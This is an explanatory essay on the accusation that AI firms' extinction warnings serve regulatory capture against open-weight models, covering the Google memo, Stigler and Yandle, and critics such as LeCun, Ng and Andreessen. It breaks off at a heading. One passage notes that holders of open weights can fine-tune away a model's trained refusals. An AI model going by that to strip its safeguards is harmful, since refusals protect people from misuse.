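# The charge that AI risk warnings protect large firms from open-source competition

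## The terms of the dispute and how it began

Since 2023, researchers, companies and investors who favour openly released artificial intelligence have accused leading AI companies, such as OpenAI and Google, of warning about catastrophe, including human extinction, for commercial gain. They say the warnings encourage governments to write rules that large firms can afford to follow but developers who give their models away cannot. The accused companies reply that the dangers are real. Both sides have money at stake. The dispute draws on an old argument among economists about who benefits from regulation. It also arises from how AI models are made and shared, since a training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars but produces a file, which anyone who has it can copy.

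### Open weights and open source

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to example data, and by the end they hold almost everything the model has learned. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, so a person who has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

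Most companies that sell AI offer closed models, whose weights stay on the company's own servers while customers use the model through a chat window or programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off an account or correct the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that users can then run the model on a private machine, keep sensitive data off other firms' servers, share copies, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A small developer can therefore adapt a model to legal drafting, or to a minority language that its makers neglected, without paying for the original training.

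Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a user who has the weights can also train the refusals away without the developer knowing. Frontier models are the most capable that exist at a given time, and running and retraining the largest of them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk of misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

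Nobody can recall an open model once it has been published. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, note that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but can never reverse that decision.

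People on both sides of the dispute often say "open source" when they mean open weight. Open source is the stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI based on the freedoms to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To support those freedoms, a developer must release the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share but must describe it in full. Llama, the family of Meta models that set off much of the early argument, does not meet this definition because its licence restricts what users may do and Meta released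 code for running the models but not for training them. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter a model but may be unable to reproduce it.

### Moats and the Google memo

Investors use the word "moat", a term associated with Warren Buffett, for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. A company that sells access to a closed model recovers the cost of training by charging for use. If a comparable model is free to download, any cloud provider can host it and charge little more than the cost of computing, and a large customer can run it without paying for the model. The company selling the closed model then has to stay clearly ahead in quality, sell something besides the model, or cut its prices.

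This threat became concrete in early 2023. Meta announced Llama on 24 February, publishing the code but holding back the weights, which leaked on 3 March. The licence still forbade commercial use, but hobbyists and university groups now had a capable model to experiment with. Within about two weeks, a programmer had it running at a usable speed on an ordinary MacBook, without a specialised graphics chip.

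A Google engineer wrote a memo on what open-source competition meant for the company. Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau and reported that the memo circulated internally in early April. It became public on 4 May, when Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in the newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They presented it as one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

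Sernau's case rested on cost. A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets a developer train a small add-on to a model without changing its original weights. It writes the change to each large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables, which cuts the number of values to be learned by a factor of up to several thousand. Fine-tuning that had needed a research organisation now needed, in Sernau's words, "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He put the cost of a typical add-on at about $100. People could also swap and stack the add-ons, because they are small and separate from the original weights.

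Sernau supported the claim with a timeline of results. A group from several universities trained a model called Vicuna for $300 and reported quality close to that of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, though he called the evaluation suspect because it used another AI model, GPT-4, as the judge. The group had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and it later became a separate grievance. In April a Berkeley team released Koala, which cost $100 to train, and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. They preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Both comparisons measured how much a judge liked a chatbot's replies. The low prices covered only the adaptation, since most of the projects started from weights that Meta had paid to train.

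Sernau concluded from this that Google could not expect to charge for a model with usage restrictions once a free, unrestricted model of similar quality was available. He thought secrecy was a poor defence, since researchers moved between companies and took what they knew with them. He proposed that Google publish the weights of some of its smaller models and lead the open community, as it had done with its Chrome browser and Android phone software. He did not suggest asking governments for protection. He also thought that one large company, Meta, had already won, because outsiders were improving its design for free and it could build their improvements into its own products. Publishing weights could therefore also be a commercial strategy, at least for a firm that did not depend on selling access to its models.

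### Capture, and rules that an industry asks for

A firm with little protection from competitors can also ask the state to provide it. Economists who study this start from *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971 by the economist George Stigler. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries demand. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit.

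Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes for its product or promote complements to it, and help in fixing prices. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of the money, a problem that a barrier to entry avoids. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938. He argued that such rules survive in a democracy because each one costs the ordinary voter too little to be worth learning about, while the industry has every reason to provide campaign money and organised votes in return.

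Stigler's case study concerned an established industry and a cheaper newcomer. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the American railways, and every state limited truck size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Stigler found that limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks took less of the railways' business) and where the roads were good. This pattern fits lobbying by railways and farmers, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that safety could also explain it, because thinly populated states have long rail hauls and can tolerate heavy trucks more safely.

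People now use the phrase "regulatory capture", which does not occur in Stigler's paper, for two different things. One is an existing agency drifting into serving the industry it supervises, which political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had described in the 1950s. The other is an industry or its largest firms asking for a new rule because it would keep competitors out. The United States had no regulator dedicated to AI in 2023, so critics who spoke of capture that year mostly meant the second.

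Stigler saw limits to what industries could get from politics, and he observed that small firms carry more weight there than in the market. When Washington rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Carrigan and Coglianese add that events soon went against the stronger reading of his theory, since the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade and adopted environmental rules that industry had fought. They also object that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without showing one. Capture in the full sense means that the public loses, but a rule can serve both interests, and it can serve the public while still tilting the market. According to a summary by Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman made this last point about the requirement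 that American drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective, because large companies bear the expense far more easily than small innovators.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how self-interest and conviction can lead different groups to support the same law. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed it because it closed the legal shops for a day. Neither group had to deceive or even speak to the other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that durable social regulation needs both, since the Baptists supply a public justification and the bootleggers supply money and political effort. He looked for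 the bootleggers' influence in the details of a law. The original bootleggers, for example, would not have backed a ban on Sunday drinking, because they did not want people to drink less. In modern regulation, he treated stricter standards for newcomers than for existing firms as a clue. His favourite example was a 1977 American law that made every new coal-fired power station install costly equipment for cleaning its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the law.

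### From the Llama leak to Bletchley

While developers were tinkering with Llama, the public argument about the dangers of AI grew louder. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The same month Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that publishing the weights of very powerful models would be unwise. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Sutskever's two reasons. He expected such models to make it easy one day to cause great harm, but he said competition was the more pressing reason for secrecy at the time.

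SemiAnalysis published the Google memo on May 4. On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he wanted regulation of AI. Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill that month to create a federal agency to regulate it. On May 30 several hundred researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk of AI. In June the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

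Investors began using the economists' terms almost immediately. Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups and who sat on Meta's board, applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in a June essay and again in a July podcast. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) covered the podcast. Meta released Llama 2 in July, this time publishing the weights deliberately and permitting most commercial use. In September another investor, Bill Gurley, quoted Stigler's sentence about industry acquiring regulation at a conference in Los Angeles and used it to criticize the AI companies.

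The accusations peaked in autumn 2023, around the time of two government initiatives. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government and told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. On 1 and 2 November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending nations mandated the series of scientific reports that Bengio and colleagues continued in 2026. In late October Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, publicly accused large AI companies of using fear to shape the rules. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in defence of openness on 31 October.

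## What LeCun, Ng, Mozilla and the investors claimed

The accusation contains five claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The motive claim is that AI companies spread fear of catastrophe because they profit from it. The lobbying claim is that they asked governments for rules that would hold back open models. The exclusion claim is that such rules entrench large firms, regardless of who asked for them. The danger claim is that the companies and their allies overstate the risks of AI. The openness claim is that open models make AI safer and the AI market more competitive.

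The critics of 2023 did not all make the same claims, and they disagreed about whether the companies believed their own warnings. A company might sincerely believe its warnings and still lobby for a rule that shuts out rivals. A rule might also favour large firms that never asked for it, as Peltzman thought American drug regulation could. Someone who warns of a danger for money may still be right about the danger.

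### Yann LeCun

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning the public about the technology. LeCun thought they were badly mistaken and that large companies were taking advantage of the alarm.

LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, that regulating AI research too early could produce regulatory capture in the name of safety. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* summarises the interview. LeCun blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" in leading companies, which in his view trusted only themselves to develop AI safely, an attitude he called "incredibly arrogant". Arrogance is a different motive from greed,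 and an arrogant executive can still be sincere.

In the same interview LeCun called it "preposterous" to think that the AI of the day could wipe out humanity. He said that current models did not understand the physical world and could not plan or truly reason, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too optimistic about how soon AI would match people. He had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in most areas. He expected people to stay in charge of them because he saw no link between intelligence and wanting to dominate, and argued that if there were one, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

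On 29 October, LeCun wrote in a post on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were trying to capture the regulation of the industry. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes the sentence. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* mistakenly lists Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI in place of Amodei. LeCun also said that "fear-mongering" by Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell was giving the lobbyists ammunition. His account had the same two groups as Yandle's, with alarmed scientists as the Baptists and the companies as the bootleggers.

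LeCun was inconsistent about whether the companies believed their own warnings. Hugging Face hosts a collection of his posts from that autumn. In one, he wrote that at least one big technology company was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk", which implies that others were lying. In another, he accused Hassabis, Amodei and Altman of scaring governments but added that he knew Hassabis, at least, to be "sincere in his claims". If Hassabis was sincere, the claim about motive is wrong for one of the three men LeCun named, although Google could still benefit from the rules that Hassabis's warnings encouraged.

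LeCun most feared concentrated control of AI. He expected AI assistants to replace search engines and filter almost everything people read. Love (2023), in *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, reported his warning that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control people's entire "digital diet". LeCun called this a catastrophe and wrote that it kept him up at night. He proposed open platforms that people all over the world could correct and extend, much as volunteers write Wikipedia.

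A few companies could control what people read even if AI were also very dangerous, so this reasoning doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. But LeCun concluded that governments should leave open models alone, and that conclusion holds only if the danger is smaller than the harm from concentration. He argued about this with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute. By LeCun's account, Tegmark held that existential risk had nothing to do with open source.

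Most of LeCun's arguments about danger in 2023 concerned machines that might take over, rather than the more common objection to publishing weights, which is that criminals or terrorists could use them. On misuse, he wrote that a language model might help someone find instructions for a biological weapon a little faster than a search engine would, but the person would still have to know how to do the hard laboratory work. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger that a released model adds beyond what existing tools allow. LeCun had no measurements to support it, and he complained that the field lacked reliable data. He welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute because he hoped it would supply some.

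He also insisted that he was "not anti-regulation". He supported rules for products sold to the public, but opposed rules for research and development and anything that would make open-source AI illegal or difficult. He particularly disliked thresholds, which apply a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. He recalled an old export control on computers that could perform more than a billion calculations a second, a limit that Sony's PlayStation 2 games console exceeded when it came out in 2000. A fixed limit can quickly go out of date, but a regulator can raise it, so the example is a better argument for revising thresholds than for doing without them.

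LeCun repeated his case at the United Nations in 2026, after leaving Meta and starting his own company. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun now spoke of an "information diet" and said that people need many different AI assistants for the same reason they need a varied press, since no AI system is free of bias. Most countries cannot afford to build a leading language model, and he judged the models some of them had built to be good but not great.

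He proposed that they build one together. Project Tapestry, which he had started with colleagues from the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, would let each participant train a shared model on its own computers and data. Participants would exchange only parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody would have to hand over data. Anyone could then adapt the finished model. LeCun said that the first workshop, in Paris in May, had drawn participants from countries including India, Japan, Vietnam and several members of the European Union, and from companies including IBM and Nvidia.

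In 2023 he had written that open models would "soon become unbeatable". In 2026 he said only that a worldwide effort could overtake the closed systems, though he still called the victory of open platforms inevitable. He pointed to the early 2000s, when cheap standard hardware and open-source software displaced the expensive servers that internet companies bought from firms such as Sun Microsystems. The comparison is weak in one respect, because volunteers could write much of that software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the computing used in a large training run, a cost that Tapestry is an attempt to share.

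LeCun's claim about danger had also grown broader. He told the UN audience that the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes were "very widely overstated", and he compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He offered no evidence about either risk. He also did not accuse anyone of spreading fear for profit, though he had done so as recently as November 2025, over Anthropic's report of an AI-run cyberattack. But Belshaw suggested in his introduction to the transcript that the exaggeration was probably meant to destroy open-source alternatives through regulation.

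### Andrew Ng

Ng made the claim about motives most plainly. He taught at Stanford, where Altman had been one of his students, and ran AI Fund, which backs start-ups. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear as a weapon to argue for laws that would do great damage to the open-source community.

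Business Insider wrote in its report on the interview that big technology companies were "lying" about some of the risks, but Ng doesn't use that word in any of the remarks it quotes. He did say that companies were creating the fear to avoid competition. That comes close to accusing them of bad faith, though people can also spread a fear they share. Ng also doesn't name a company in the quoted remarks. Business Insider added the names of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May.

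Ng expected fear of human extinction to lead governments to require licences for AI, which he thought could crush innovation. A licensing requirement is hardest on developers who give their models away. A company that sells access can pay lawyers out of revenue and promise the regulator that it will monitor its customers, while a university group that publishes its model's weights has no such revenue and cannot control how others use them. Ng accepted that some regulation might be necessary and asked governments to design it thoughtfully.

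Ng returned to the subject when he announced the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that his greatest fear for the future of AI was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would help lobbyists obtain rules that suppress open source. He did not say who had exaggerated the risks. This claim is weaker than the one in the interview and easier to defend, since it would hold even if the exaggerated fear had come entirely from academics.

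### Mozilla's statement and the people who signed it

LeCun and Ng both signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, two days after LeCun's post. It contains neither man's accusation. The signatories named no company, attributed no motive to anyone and did not mention extinction, so a person could have signed without believing that any executive had exaggerated AI's risks.

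They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also argued that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation.

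The argument from scrutiny relies on how ordinary software is fixed. An outsider who finds a flaw can report it, and the maker can send every user a repair. This works less clearly for open models, because a repair does not reach the copies already in circulation. Honest users also want some of the abilities that worry critics, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. The signatories did not discuss this difference between open models and ordinary software. They called for investment in independent research, in tools that help regulators monitor large AI systems, and in lowering barriers for newcomers who want to build responsible AI. They did not ask for open models to be exempt from regulation.

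The text was mild enough to attract people who agreed on little else. Mozilla counted 1,821 signatures. The signatories included Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and three people from Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also signed, as did Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. They were joined by the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs. The signatories acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. The list is therefore good evidence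 of wide support for openness, but it doesn't support the charge that AI companies were acting in bad faith.

A week later, the Mozilla Foundation took almost the opposite position to LeCun's. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to a group of senators, the foundation's president, Surman (2023), wrote that the United States needed AI regulation soon and that binding rules should apply to open-source developers too. He also urged the senators to be sceptical of claims that government should regulate only the applications of AI, because a model's developer is often best placed to fix a fault that arose in training.

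Surman made a version of the lobbying claim. He wrote that some parties, whom he did not name, were already pressing for rules that would exempt them or lock in their market position. He warned that a restrictive licensing system would put start-ups and open-source developers at a severe disadvantage and turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. But he also wrote that many companies were using talk of openness "as a facade" for their own interests, and that a small nonprofit should not face the same liability rules as a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy. Meta fits that last description well, although he did not mention it.

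By March 2024 Mozilla was willing to allege a motive. It wrote that leading AI companies cited fears of misuse to justify secrecy, and that beneath these arguments lay "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight" (Mozilla, 2024). It inferred the agenda from the companies' move toward closed models and quoted no internal document or official. The accusation appeared in Mozilla's announcement of a letter it had organised with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, for the Commerce Department's study of open models. The letter's nearly 50 signatories argued more carefully, citing researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had found only limited evidence that open models create risks that closed models do not. They asked the department to judge open models by that marginal risk.

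### The investors

Marc Andreessen (2023) had made the fullest version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, months before LeCun and Ng. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists and cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. He wrote that they would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors protected from start-ups and open source. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. Reformers had wanted it to break up banks that were too big to fail, but by his account the banks took over the drafting and ended up larger.

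Yandle's bootleggers did not need to deceive anyone. Andreessen's are "cynical operators" who win by using sincere people as cover, and he thought this happens even when the sincere people are right. His claim therefore requires only that the companies made use of the fear, not that they invented it, which makes it easier to support than Ng's.

Andreessen then extended the accusation beyond the companies, writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger too. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence. It led to a report in which Stanford researchers examined both the benefits and the dangers of AI and found many benefits and some causes for concern. Andreessen also suspected that some scientists who warned about their own inventions were claiming importance for themselves,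 and he described the AI risk movement as an apocalyptic cult. Neither vanity nor religious fervour is a commercial motive, and people moved by religious fervour would presumably believe what they say.

He conceded that exposing people's motives does not answer their arguments, then discussed five risks. He rejected four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He answered the first by arguing that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control, and that it cannot want anything because it is not alive. He complained that those who disagreed could not say what evidence would prove them wrong. His own argument has a similar gap, because it assumes without defense that only a living thing can pursue a goal.

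The fifth risk was misuse, and on this one Andreessen agreed with the people he was criticising. He wrote that AI will, "no question", make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He still opposed restrictions, because he thought the knowledge needed to build AI was already everywhere and only a totalitarian state could suppress it. He preferred to enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism and to use AI for defence. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever". He and LeCun reached the same conclusion but disagreed about misuse, the danger that matters most for open weights. LeCun thought the risk small, while Andreessen thought it real but impossible to prevent by restricting models. Experiments on how much a model adds to a terrorist's abilities could therefore refute LeCun's view without refuting Andreessen's.

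According to Confino, Andreessen said on a podcast in July 2023 that the big companies were lobbying to protect themselves from open source as well as from start-ups. He added that some policymakers in Washington were trying to work out how to ban open-source AI, which he considered an attack on free speech. When Confino's magazine asked which companies he meant, a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples. His accusation is hard to check against lobbying records because it names no one, unlike LeCun's post three months later.

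Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, argued from experience in other industries. In his September 2023 talk, he described Tropos Networks, a Benchmark portfolio company that made equipment for citywide wireless internet. Hundreds of mayors were interested, he said, but Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to get protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and similar rules spread to other states. He said the AI companies hurrying to meet the government were spreading a "negative open-source message" because they knew that open source was their biggest threat.

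The Google memo of that spring shows that at least one engineer at a leading company saw open source as a threat, but not that the company turned to government for help. The Tropos story is about a different industry. Mollman pairs Gurley's remark with Altman's testimony in May, when Altman told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down open-source efforts but that they would still need to "comply with things". Gurley could fairly reply that the need to comply was the problem.

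A16z later turned the complaint into a political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, wrote that successful companies seek regulatory capture in order to "pull the rope ladder up behind them", and that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups. They promised to support politicians of either party who sided with start-ups. Their grievances included the treatment of blockchain companies, obstacles to mergers and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. They discussed AI only briefly and did not mention extinction or open source. The programme relies on the exclusion claim, so it does not require any warning about AI to be insincere. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed out that the firm had by then put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into one that represents the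 cryptocurrency industry.

Four months later, Andreessen and his a16z partner Ben Horowitz made joint recommendations with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, the chief executive and the president of Microsoft, in *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They asked governments to protect open-source AI, to aim rules at the misuse of AI and to regulate only where the benefits exceed the costs. They did not accuse anyone of regulatory capture. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its signature is hard to reconcile with any version of the charge in which large companies as a group oppose open models. Meta is another exception. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), written for a16z, repeated the joint recommendations' core position that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone.

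In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. He held the company chiefly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Unlike Andreessen and Gurley, he named a single company. His complaint did not concern open models.

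### Which statements can be tested

Some of the best-known phrases in the dispute express an attitude and cannot be checked. Andreessen's label "doomers" has no bearing on whether the people it describes are right. When LeCun called restricting AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism", he assumed the point in dispute, that the restrictions would do more harm through lost knowledge than good through added safety. Mozilla's signatories ended by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison", although they had admitted near the beginning that open models carry risks. The table lists these phrases in a separate row, after the five claims that evidence could count against.

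| Claim | Who made it | What evidence would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: companies spread fear of catastrophe for profit | Ng; Gurley; Andreessen, who thought they exploited other people's fear; LeCun, with an exception for Hassabis; Mozilla in 2024; Sacks, about Anthropic | Records showing that executives held the same fears before they had products to protect, or gave up substantial revenue because of them |
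| Lobbying: companies sought rules against open rivals | LeCun, Ng, Gurley and Andreessen; Surman, about rules that protect market positions in general | Testimony, private submissions and positions on bills in which the companies asked for exemptions for open models or opposed rules that would burden them |
| Exclusion: such rules entrench large firms | All of the critics; the signatories of Mozilla's joint statement said only that the wrong regulation can do so | Rules that spare small and open developers in practice, compliance costs that are minor beside the cost of training, and no fall in new entrants or open releases after the rules take effect |
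| Danger: the companies and their allies overstate the risks | LeCun, on both takeover and misuse; Ng, on extinction; Andreessen, on everything except misuse | Controlled tests or real attacks in which open models gave much more help than existing tools, or AI systems that escaped their developers' control and did serious harm |
| Openness: open models bring safety and competition | LeCun, Andreessen, the signatories of Mozilla's joint statement, and Horowitz and colleagues | Open models too weak to affect prices or customers' choices, or public scrutiny that finds few flaws and leads to few repairs |
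| Rhetoric | "Doomers" (Andreessen); "medieval obscurantism" (LeCun); "an antidote, not a poison" (the signatories of Mozilla's joint statement) | None |

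## Whether companies invented the fear, and what a motive proves

The claim about motive combines four accusations of very different seriousness. A company might invent a danger that nobody there believes in, or exaggerate one it does believe in. Its executives might fully believe their warnings and also profit from them. Or they might believe the warnings partly because doing so is profitable, without realizing it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Only inventing and exaggerating are dishonest. Ng came closest to alleging invention, while Andreessen's argument required only that executives profit.

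Each accusation has to be tested with different evidence. Companies can't have invented a fear that other people already held. If they are exaggerating the risk, they should sound calmer in private, or when talking to investors, than when talking to legislators. If they sincerely believe in it, they should sometimes give up money because of it. Motivated reasoning is the hardest to detect, because people who have persuaded themselves will pass any test of honesty. It may show in beliefs that change when their interests change, or that stop just short of the conclusion that would cost them the most money.

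### Before there was anything to sell

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out the central argument in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) credits him with this idea of an intelligence explosion. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most later arguments about extinction concern that condition.

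Half a century later, academics still disagreed about the subject. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they surveyed experts because some people feared superintelligent machines within decades while others dismissed the matter as science fiction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. They first published the results in 2014, after DeepMind was founded but before OpenAI and Anthropic were.

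Some of the executives LeCun later accused had also voiced the fear early. In February 2015, most of a year before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He evidently saw no conflict between the fear and the business, since in June he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

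In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with colleagues that year. The paper dealt with accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. It is good evidence that he cared about safety before he had a company to protect, but it doesn't establish that he feared extinction at the time.

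The one-sentence statement of May 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all had products to sell when they signed. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Bill Gates signed too, three years after giving up his last formal role at Microsoft. A commercial motive could explain some of these signatures but not all.

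Surveys can reach researchers who have not signed public warnings about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The 1,321 who were asked and answered how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

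The figures depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question, even before the event began. People who go to such events are presumably more worried than most. The researchers' survey may have some of the same selection bias, if those who worried were more likely to fill it in.

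A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers nearer and smaller disasters. It had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Their examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a bad cyberattack might cause a loss of that size without killing anyone. The study therefore confirms that worry is widespread among experts, but it does not update the extinction figure.

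So the companies did not invent the fear. Whether they exaggerate it is a separate question, which the survey can help answer roughly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That range is well above the median researcher's estimate but includes the average, so he is more worried than most of his field, though not an outlier.

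### Hinton's reply to Ng

Hinton replied to Ng in a late October post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). He described Ng's view as a claim that extinction was "a big-tech conspiracy" and cited himself as evidence against it, since he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. He had given the same reason that May, when CNN reported his departure. Business Insider noted that LeCun took Ng's side.

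Hinton later called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google "a myth", in a podcast interview covered in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that leaving also let him talk more freely about the risks. So his resignation was less of a sacrifice than his reply to Ng implied. But he kept warning about AI after Google stopped paying him, which Ng's theory doesn't explain. He also said that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by it. He was talking about Google, but the remark applies equally to the scientists on Meta's payroll who said the opposite.

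Elon Musk also replied to Ng, writing that the risk came from supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage." Musk had recently founded an AI company and might have welcomed rules that kept start-ups out, yet his warning applied to firms like his.

### Who sounds the alarm and who doesn't

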